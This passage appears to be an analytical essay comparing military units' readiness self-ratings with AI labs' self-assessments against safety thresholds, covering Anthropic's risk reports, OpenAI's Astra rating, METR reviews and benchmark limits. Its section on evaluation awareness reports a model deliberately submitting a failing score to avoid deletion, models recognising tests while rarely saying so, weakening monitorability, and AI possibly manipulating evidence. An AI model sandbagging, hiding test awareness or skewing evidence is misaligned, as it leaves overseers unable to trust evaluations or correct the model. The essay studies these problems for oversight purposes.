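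The public sentence was defensible as a best guess. If the estimate was just under two and probably a little high, the chance that the true figure exceeded two was somewhat below half. But the sentence should have mentioned a chance that large. Under the Joint Chiefs' rules, units round their percentages before looking up the grade. Rounding 1.97 to a whole number in the same way would have given two.

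The analysts' doubt therefore never reached the people who read the result. Assessors on the USS *Fitzgerald* likewise recorded communication problems in their notes but left the pattern out of their summary. Anthropic had a reason to withhold technical details that might help competitors, but it is hard to see how a competitor could have used a bare admission that the company might have passed its own threshold.

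The phrase "not yet" also covers only half of the policy's test, because Anthropic must consider the threshold met if it expects a doubling, even if it has not observed one. A company that estimates its speed-up at just under twofold, and sees signs that research is still accelerating, would need some reason to expect the speed-up to stop there. One could read "expect" to cover only a doubling that the company confidently foresees. The policy does not specify how soon the doubling must come or how likely it must be.

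Anthropic had planned to complete several measures by the time its models reached this threshold, including ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, and testing of its own safeguards that would find more flaws than paid outsiders do. It reported some progress, but thezvi judged that it was not close to finishing. Declaring the threshold met in August would have meant an awkward admission that the company was behind, though this doesn't prove that it skewed its rating.

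### The threshold is met

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the doubling that marks this threshold would be a sign that a runaway might be coming, not that one had begun.

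On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a more recent estimate, based partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The measurable evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures below come from Brinsa and from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

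| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other labs' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Even with months of access, an outside team could not tell from the benchmarks whether the pace of progress had barely increased or nearly tripled. That makes Anthropic's difficulty with the same question in August easier to excuse.

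The choice of comparison period adds to the difficulty. METR compared recent progress with a period that may have included a slow stretch for Anthropic, but under the policy, the comparison should be with the fastest sustained progress before AI helped much. Suppose the index rose by an average of 10 points a year in the earlier period, and by 13 a year in its best sustained stretch, and now rises by 20. Progress would have doubled relative to the average, but not by the policy's measure, because 20 is only about one and a half times 13.

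AI's share of the acceleration is less of an obstacle. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The policy only requires it to be plausible that AI is substantially responsible, so even a much lower share might be enough.

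Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She notes that models improve through both computing power and better algorithms, and that researchers mostly work on the algorithms. For overall progress to double without more computing power, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times, and by more as the easy ideas run out.

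Cotra estimates a speed-up of roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal Slack polls, where they voted by reacting with emoji. The two figures are strikingly close, but Cotra's model is very simple and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the agreement should probably not count for much.

Early that month, Anthropic warned in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed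 from current models.

The criterion had included expectations since July, so the August report could have reached the same verdict in the same way. Anthropic already believed in August that it might have passed a factor of two, but only the private version of the report made that clear. Newer models may still have changed the company's mind, since the August report covered only the period up to 15 July and almost four months had passed.

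### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic rated its own safeguards against biological weapons too favourably for a more mundane reason. Since May 2025 its ASL-3 protections had included classifiers meant to block help with such weapons, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

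About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer.

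The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, which rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August the company corrected that rating to "low" and admitted that it had not considered the feedback platforms.

It also looked for harm, using another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to scan everything people typed during the eleven months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately attacking the models to test them. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the test attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring if Sonnet 5 did not miss much. Most conversations were also short, which makes it less likely that anyone got extended help.

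Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew about the gap in February. The Navy crews who recorded only 18 percent of their ships' defects similarly could not report what they had not noticed. But honest mistakes of this kind still make ratings too favourable, because an unnoticed gap can make safeguards weaker than the lab thinks, but hardly ever stronger. A careful lab should therefore assume that its safeguards are somewhat weaker than they look on paper. Anthropic drew much the same lesson, writing that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

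In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic reported another lapse, in which a few contractors had obtained a key to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic ended this access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

### When the labs were stricter

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, describing the move as a precaution. It had not concluded that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but wrote that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It kept the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Anthropic rated Opus 4's capabilities cautiously, but a lab that does this can still be too optimistic about its safeguards. Anthropic had just narrowed the security standard and was leaving the classifiers off on one set of platforms.

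Anthropic was also strict with itself in August 2026, when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" although it believed that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and the uncertainty they had created. Senior people at the company disagreed about the decision. thezvi thought the old rating would have been misleading at best and was inclined to call the risk "medium".

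Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 compare the misalignment chapter with internal documents. Its review described the chapter as largely faithful to them, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but METR made a similar criticism of the chapters on automated research.

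Anthropic made a less cautious judgement about the higher weapons threshold, which covers new and more dangerous chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic accepted that its models might significantly help the relevant attackers but judged that they did not meet the threshold. Before the threshold's wording changed in May, significant help would have been enough if the weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19. The admission makes the change look more convenient for Anthropic, but it does not establish that a model would have crossed the old threshold, because Anthropic may have had less destructive weapons in mind.

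OpenAI's rating of Astra is the clearest case of a lab rating its own model unfavourably. The company's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before, based on early tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out this level. It designated Astra Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the announcement.

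OpenAI published its doubt within a day and began to act on it before the tests had finished. It put Astra into isolated testing environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the model's weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, and could prompt a security team to interrupt the model.

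OpenAI's pause was narrower than the halt to development that its framework required for a Critical model, because Astra work that met the new security requirements could continue. On 7 August the pause still went further than the framework strictly required, because "cannot rule out" was not yet a designation. From 1 September the halt applied unless the new security requirements counted as the missing safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided whether they did.

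OpenAI soon released Astra to the public as GPT-6 Astra, despite its Critical rating. By November a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the strongest models publicly available. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. A lab can therefore be frank about a dangerous capability without delaying release for long, if it expects to approve its own safeguards a few weeks later. The frankness is still useful, because outsiders then know which safeguards to ask about.

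### Bias or honest doubt?

A lab trying to hide danger would not have published most of this, and nothing here resembles outright falsification, such as a sergeant printing certificates with other people's names on them. OpenAI announced a preliminary result that was bad for it. Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap and voluntarily revisited and raised its February estimate of the risk. METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk from automated research both times.

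However, the mistakes in presentation all made the models look safer. Anthropic counted a missing answer as a reassuring one, left its strongest doubt about the doubling out of the public report, and wrote at least one part of the misalignment chapter too reassuringly. If these were random slips, some would probably have made the models look more dangerous. But there are only three, and METR was looking mainly for understated risk, so it was more likely to notice errors in that direction.

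The two labs also resolved their doubts differently from case to case. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it acted as if the model had. In August 2026 it thought research had plausibly doubled in speed, but reported that it had not. Changes in the policy's wording partly explain this difference. In 2025 Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. Under the current policy, the automated-research threshold is met only "if we determine" that it is, so the company can treat it as unmet when the evidence is unclear.

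Whether safeguards were ready may explain more. Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections ready for Claude Opus 4, but its preparations for automated research were unfinished in August 2026. That fits a bias in which a lab finds it easier to admit that a model is dangerous when it already knows what to do about it. Astra is a counterexample, since OpenAI had to write new security requirements and interrupt work to meet them.

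thezvi expects labs to take their thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, thezvi predicts, the lab will find a way around the line. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line, the lab will act as if it had crossed. This fits the record fairly well, and it may even lead to good decisions while the people making them have good judgement. But the Navy's commanders in Japan also believed they could tell which expired certifications mattered.

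## Are labs and military units under the same pressures?

The military record is a useful guide to AI labs only if labs have similar reasons to misjudge themselves. The table below compares a commander's rating of a unit with a lab's ratings of its model's capabilities and of its own safeguards. A favourable capability rating puts the model below a threshold. The lab columns follow Anthropic's policy, and other labs' approval rules may differ.

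| | Unit's readiness grade | Lab's capability judgement | Lab's safeguard judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates | The unit's commander | Company specialists draft it; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it | The same people |
| What a favourable rating brings | A good name for the commander, and a unit that counts as available | No new safeguards and no delay | A reason to go ahead with the model |
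| What an unfavourable rating costs | The commander looks worse than others, though the unit may get more people or equipment | Expensive safeguards and perhaps a delay, though also publicity for a powerful model | Delay, more spending on protection, and embarrassment |
| Who can overrule it | Superiors must approve large upgrades, but otherwise can only correct errors and add comments | Under the policy, normally nobody; the board and the trust hear afterwards | The same, unless the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risk from rivals' models, when both must approve |

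### Which way each rating leans

Military units rating their readiness and AI labs judging their safeguards are under much the same pressure, because both are grading their own work. A good grade lets them get on with the job, while a bad one means admitting that they have fallen short and spending time or money to catch up. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It publishes the goals partly to put pressure on itself.

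Commanders also have some reason to rate their units too low. In one earlier edition of its readiness regulation, the US Army ordered them to file reports that "neither mask nor exaggerate readiness deficiencies". In another, it noted that headquarters could use the reports as a basis for requesting resources. The Pentagon as a whole has the same incentive, since it made readiness a central justification for its 2017 and 2018 funding requests, according to *Defining Readiness* (Rumbaugh, 2017). But the pressure on individual commanders to rate their units too high seems to be stronger, judging by what officers told Wong and Gerras.

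The capability judgement is different because two commercial motives pull it in opposite directions. The cost of safeguards gives a lab a reason to rate its model as less capable, much as Afghan units had reason to avoid a top grade because they would lose their mentors. The wish to advertise a strong model gives the lab a reason to rate it as more capable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that "a surfeit of hype" has confused the discussion of what risk from AI is acceptable.

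A lab can satisfy both motives at once, so they don't necessarily cancel out. It can advertise how well a model writes code and still report that the model falls short of every threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. That statement would have suited both motives, though this doesn't prove that either shaped it.

The audience may matter too. In November, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. Investors might well like a company whose research is accelerating. But companies can get into serious legal trouble for misleading investors, so the filing may just have been more careful than the August report.

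Once a lab has built the safeguards that a threshold requires, crossing the threshold is much less of a burden, so the lab has less reason to underrate its model's capabilities. The pressure then falls mostly on its judgement of whether the safeguards are adequate, where it has no comparable commercial reason to be harsh on itself. Outsiders should therefore be most suspicious of a capability assessment made before the safeguards are finished, and of a safeguard assessment made when the model is ready to sell.

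### Who decides what happens next

The US Army's 2010 regulation forbade a commander's superiors to change a reported grade, even an inflated one, except to fix calculation or administrative errors, because the Army wanted the commander's personal assessment. Superiors who disagreed could add comments to the report, and those at division level and above could also send their comments separately to Army headquarters.

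When a commander reports C-1, a superior decides whether to send the battalion to war, and that superior has good reason to care whether the grade is right. At Anthropic, by contrast, the two people who approve the risk assessment also decide whether to go ahead with the model. The closest military precedent is a discouraging one, the Navy command in Japan that both prepared ships and used them.

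Khlaaf and Myers West object to this kind of arrangement on principle. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of formal risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risks, and society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in routine living. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that, with no agreed limit for AI, people with an interest in deploying it have set their own.

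Anthropic partly agrees, writing that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. When it hires outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, it excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company. Its own leaders would be unlikely to meet that standard.

Anthropic's employees do provide some check on the company. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. That could make it harder to hide a bad rating. But an employee who objects cannot stop a release, and neither can an outside tester whom the company chooses not to involve. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to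 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

### Too few labs to count

An auditor can learn a lot about military ratings by comparing units. GAO could compare destroyers based in Japan with those based in the United States, and SIGAR could count hundreds of Afghan units. But METR found only twelve AI company frameworks to compare, and their thresholds differ. Anthropic publishes just two to four Risk Reports a year.

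With so few cases, it is hard to tell bias from bad luck. If a rater's mistakes are random, each equally likely to make the rater look better or worse, three mistakes will all make the rater look better one time in eight. Anthropic's three errors of presentation, all of them reassuring, are therefore only weak evidence of bias. If an auditor found 30 mistakes in unit reports and 24 made the units look better, chance alone would produce 24 or more such mistakes less than one time in a thousand.

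There are so few labs that an outsider can read every public verdict in full, whereas Congress has to rely on summaries of unit reports, which can hide an inflated grade. But a single wrong rating also matters more when there are so few labs. The armed forces can usually replace an unready battalion with a ready one, while one lab's mistake about a dangerous model could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

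### What would prove a rating wrong?

Exercises and war eventually test a readiness rating, though imperfectly. The Navy's certification exercises missed weaknesses that only the collisions exposed. Still, an army can stage a mock battle, see a C-1 battalion get lost, and correct the rating before a war.

Labs can't rely on a catastrophe to test a capability threshold, because the threshold is meant to prevent one. Going without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the safeguards are good. Suppose one lab's safeguards leave a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and another's leave a 5 percent chance. The first lab has a 97 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for three years, and the second has an 86 percent chance. Three safe years therefore barely help anyone tell which lab is more careful, although both labs will probably feel reassured. Navy commanders were similarly reassured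 when ships sailed with expired certifications and came back undamaged.

Labs do get feedback from smaller failures. When people get past a model's classifiers, the lab learns that its safeguards are weaker than it thought, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed what one of OpenAI's unreleased models could do. Public use can also reveal abilities that a lab's tests missed. But a lab that underrates how much its model helps with biological weapons may not find out until somebody builds one.

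### Ratings that go out of date

A battalion's grade can go out of date within weeks, as people leave and vehicles break down. Besides the monthly report, the US Army required a new one whenever a significant change affected a unit's status. Anthropic's Risk Reports can be up to six months apart, and each can describe the models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The latest report may therefore describe the models as they were seven months earlier, just before the next one comes out.

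The policy does require Anthropic to publish extra analysis in the meantime, either when it releases a significantly more capable model or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. But the company makes that determination itself, so an internal model whose risks it underestimates may not get the extra analysis.

The speed of AI development also makes outside checks less useful. SIGAR published its comparison of the Afghan rating scales in 2014, about three years after the disputed change to the top grade. The comparison was still useful because an Afghan battalion had much the same job in 2014 as in 2011. A three-year AI audit would probably describe a model that few people still used. Even METR's review of Anthropic's August report, which took only 12 weeks, came out five days before the company announced that it had met the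 threshold.

### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may be able to hide an ability during a test, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. In either case the lab's rating comes out too favourable, even if everyone at the lab is honest. Soldiers also know when inspectors are coming, and they can tidy the barracks and borrow spare parts, but a crew that can't shoot straight won't pass a gunnery test just because it knows it is being tested.

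The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the correct answers to a test, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. IAPS also cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 could tell that it was being evaluated in 80 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the previous model. Opus 4.6 mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent for the previous model, so a lab can't rely on its models to disclose that they recognize a test.

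More recent figures come from Anthropic's audits of its models' behaviour, which use tools for examining a model's internal workings. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the evidence suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for three other recent models was between 32 and 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Readers can't correct for the effect without knowing its direction and size. The model might have behaved better than usual in all of those cases, or some of the choices might have had nothing to do with safety.

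If tests become less reliable, labs will have to depend more on catching bad behaviour while their models are in use, which is also getting harder. AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested leading models before release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

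Unlike military equipment, AI models may also come to do much of the research behind their own risk assessments. Anthropic raises this possibility in its recommendations for the automated-research threshold and warns that developers would then have to consider whether AI systems had manipulated much of the key evidence.

### Abilities nobody has seen

The best reason to think the comparison is misleading is that readiness ratings describe known tasks, while capability thresholds describe abilities that nobody has yet seen. Armies have long experience of crossing rivers, so they can write a standard for a crossing and watch a battalion attempt one. When Anthropic wrote its threshold for new biological weapons, nobody had seen an AI model stand in for a world-leading specialist, and it was not obvious what evidence would prove that one could. A commander who reports an untrained battalion as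 trained has misreported against a clear standard. A lab that revises its threshold, or changes its mind about a model, may still be learning what the standard should be, and it would be unfair to call that inflation or drift.

This is partly right, but the military also rates things it hasn't seen. Under the US Army's 2010 regulation, superiors could send a unit to do a task it had never demonstrated if its commander had rated the task a "qualified yes". The commander was making a forecast, just as a lab does. However, the regulation had a separate grade for untested forecasts and called for a plain "yes" to reflect demonstrated performance whenever possible. When a lab reports that a model is below a threshold, a reader can't tell from the verdict alone whether good tests ruled the ability out or the lab has just seen no sign of it.

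Many thresholds also describe work that people already do. Security researchers know how to find flaws in software, and Anthropic's researchers know what their own jobs involve. By the time a model is close to a threshold, the lab can test it rather than imagine its abilities, as OpenAI could with Astra. The objection is therefore weakest near a threshold, when the rating matters most.

The motive to be optimistic remains when a judgment is uncertain, and it may even have more influence. Many of the false reports that officers admitted to were about training, which is harder to measure than vehicles. If an AI model's new ability is even harder to judge than a crew's training, bias will probably affect the verdict more, and outsiders will find that bias harder to prove.

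The objection is stronger for drift. The Joint Chiefs can keep the 70 percent line for T-2 for years because what counts as a qualified crew changes slowly. Anthropic could not have kept its 2023 thresholds unchanged while it was still learning what its models could do, so the number of revisions is poor evidence of bad faith.

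## Do objective metrics keep ratings honest?

For decades, the armed forces have replaced opinion with measurement to guard against overly generous raters. Many of their numbers have been accurate, but problems have come from what the numbers leave out and from what leaders do when a number is bad.

### The 80 percent order

A mission-capable rate is the share of time that a type of aircraft can fly and carry out at least one of its missions. Maintenance crews record the condition of each aircraft, so nobody has to judge the squadron as a whole. The rate still depends on definitions. A fighter that can do only one of its missions counts as much as one that can do them all. The Air Force also leaves out aircraft in major overhaul. If 20 of a fleet's 100 jets are being overhauled and 60 of the other 80 work, the rate is 75 percent, although only 60 percent of the fleet can fly.

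On 17 September 2018 James Mattis, then defence secretary, ordered the services to raise the mission-capable rates of four fighters (the F-16, F/A-18, F-22 and F-35) to at least 80 percent by the end of fiscal year 2019, just over 12 months away. The F-22's rate was then about 50 percent.

The Navy announced in September 2019 that its F/A-18E/F Super Hornets had reached the target. The Air Force's fighters had not reached it, and in May 2020 General Charles Q. Brown, then the nominee to lead the Air Force, gave the Senate each fighter's best monthly rate. Their averages for the whole fiscal year were lower.

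| Aircraft | Best month, fiscal 2019 | Average, fiscal 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 75% (June) | about 73% (F-16C) |
| F-35 | 74% (September) | about 62% (F-35A) |
| F-22 | 68% (April) | about 51% |

Brown also told the senators that the Pentagon had decided not to require 80 percent in fiscal 2020. The Air Force had gone back to letting its commands decide what rate each aircraft needed. Mattis had left office less than four months after giving the order.

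The Pentagon abandoned the target only after all three of the Air Force's fighters had missed it, although there were arguments for dropping it. A single figure was crude for four aircraft of different ages and designs, and a hurricane damaged the F-22's main training base weeks after the order. A squadron under pressure to reach a number can also do it in unhelpful ways, such as flying less so that fewer things break.

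The order failed to get most of the aircraft to 80 percent, but the measurement worked, because nobody could report 51 percent as 80. More recent figures also record missed goals plainly. In March 2026 GAO told the Senate that the CH-47F Chinook, the Army's only heavy-lift cargo helicopter, had missed its mission-capable goal in every fiscal year from 2015 to 2024. The C-130J transport had met its goal in one of those ten years and the B-2 bomber in four. Officials attributed much of this to a lack of trained maintenance staff, with only two technicians qualified for one kind of work on the B-2. The Chinook's ten straight misses reflect poorly on the Army's maintenance, but they also suggest that its reporting was honest, since a commander with the power to upgrade the rate might well have found a reason to do so at least once.

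Counts can still mislead when the data are incomplete. GAO also told the senators that the Navy did not track how many of a ship's assigned sailors were unavailable for duty, for example because they were ill or on loan to another ship. In GAO's survey of ships' executive officers, 63 percent said it was moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors they had. The coalition in Afghanistan also overlooked absences when it graded battalions on soldiers assigned instead of soldiers present.

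### Better supplied, but not always more capable

Accurate numbers can also improve when what matters does not. Congress had provided extra money from 2017 to restore readiness and wanted to know what the money had achieved. GAO sorted selected forces into 19 mission areas, such as fighters, destroyers and attack submarines. It then used units' DRRS reports for fiscal years 2017 to 2019 to calculate how often units in each area had reported each grade.

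Resource readiness, the C-level, improved in 10 of the 19 areas, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Mission capability, the commander's answer to whether the unit can do its job, improved in only five. (The magazine places all five on land, which can't be right, because GAO had only three mission areas there.)

One explanation is that money buys spare parts fairly quickly, but crews need time to learn to fight with what they have been given. Another is that the services were managing what they had targets for. The Army, Marine Corps and Air Force had each set a goal for the share of units at C-1 or C-2, ranging from 66 to 80 percent, but officials said no service had a goal for mission capability. Commanders may also have been judging themselves against harder missions, since the Pentagon's 2018 strategy had shifted attention to war with powerful states. GAO's public figures are not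 enough to separate these explanations, and its samples did not represent the whole force. Still, anyone who followed only the rating with targets would have thought the recovery was going better than commanders did.

Even with that rating, GAO found gaps between the goals and reported readiness when it applied the range of 66 to 80 percent to land, sea, air, space and cyber forces.

The services also kept changing what they measured. Between December 2017 and December 2018, in the middle of the period GAO was comparing, the Navy stopped using "lost operational days", the number of days ships and submarines could not operate because maintenance had overrun. It replaced this with a duration index, the time maintenance took divided by the time planned for it.

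Suppose ten ships are each scheduled to spend 200 days in a shipyard and each take 260. The fleet loses 600 days, and the index is 1.3. If only five ships go in the next year and run equally late, the fleet loses 300 days, but the index is still 1.3. The index is a fairer measure of the shipyards but a worse measure of how much time the fleet has lost. Both measures would show no delay if planners had scheduled 260 days. The Navy may have had good reasons to switch, but switching made the two years harder to compare.

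Congress had required the Pentagon to create metrics for each of the five domains, but the Pentagon kept tracking recovery by service, arguing that this already covered land, sea and air. Some space units did not have to report their readiness at all.

### Tests that stop working once models pass them

AI labs also have a kind of objective metric, the rule-out test. The lab chooses a task that any model above a threshold should be able to do. If a model fails, the lab can conclude that it is below the threshold. If it passes, the lab learns much less, because the model may still lack other abilities the threshold requires.

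Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model can do a junior researcher's job. It runs a test that 95 percent of models that can do the job would pass, as would 20 percent of those that can't. A fail would lower the chance to below 1 percent, and a pass would raise it to about 35 percent, which is worrying but not conclusive. Now suppose that models become so good at tests of this kind that 90 percent of those that can't do the job also pass. The test is then saturated, and a pass is almost no evidence that the model can do the job, since it raises the chance from 10 percent to only 10.5.

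Anthropic had roughly this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when it fell back on the staff survey that METR criticised.

METR's measurements were also reaching their limit. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person before the model's success rate falls to about half. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66. METR's set of tasks contained few very long ones, and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. If a safety policy had required new safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 had reached it.

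The obvious response is to write harder tests. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

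These tasks are closer to the work that a threshold for automated research covers, and models can still fail them. But a computer can't score how useful an evaluation is, so METR's staff had to judge that. The new test is better than the old one partly because it is less objective. A battalion's training level also depends on judgement, but METR's staff, unlike a commander, had no reason to want a particular result.

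The meaning of the older numbers is also in some doubt. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model crossing the easier range would seem to be improving unusually fast.

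The speed of progress seems easier to estimate than the level a model has reached. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 percent. But if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 40 hours might then be 17 hours or 92.

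Benchmarks can also make models look more capable than they are at ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used models' benchmark scores to estimate the length of task they should complete 80 percent of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI had reported from its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, a lab that set its thresholds by benchmark alone would tend to impose safeguards too early. That is safer than imposing them too late, but it would give the lab a respectable reason to stop using the metric.

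### What is the doubling measured against?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether progress has doubled. To know that, someone has to choose a scale for measuring progress and an earlier period for comparison, even though the doubling looks as firm as the military's 70 percent line for T-2.

METR's main analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as its scale. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. The further a model's ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score, so the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders can't recalculate it.

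An analyst looks for acceleration by fitting a straight line to the scores from each of two periods and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic's recent trend is about 29 points a year, so METR's main estimate of 1.9 for this ratio implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

The estimate depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that it rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once it included more of Anthropic's unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the runaway process that the threshold is meant to warn of.) Someone limited to public models could have argued that there had been a single jump rather than lasting acceleration.

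METR's estimate dropped to 1.4 when it included every developer's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR gave two possible reasons. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

A one-time jump can also look like acceleration. Suppose a lab's score has been rising by 15 points a year, and the lab then launches a larger type of model that scores 6 points above the trend. The score rises 21 points that year, 1.4 times the usual gain, even if it rises only 15 the next year. Anthropic introduced a larger type of model, Mythos, during the period METR studied. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph to allow for a jump at that point, and the later trend was 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one,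 which is still a considerable acceleration but well short of a doubling.

The most serious dispute is over the baseline. The best score on the public index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. This was around the time labs started to rely more on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, and then by a similar factor. The later doubling may therefore reflect Anthropic adopting the same change in training methods, with AI researchers playing little part.

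METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and it had seen evidence that nostalgebraist had not. But the two views lead to different conclusions from the same graph. The pace of progress has roughly doubled if the baseline is Anthropic's own pace before October 2025, but it may hardly have changed if the baseline is what a leading lab could achieve after adopting the new methods and before AI did much of the research. Anthropic's policy sets the baseline as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, which helps, but someone still has to decide when AI began to contribute much.

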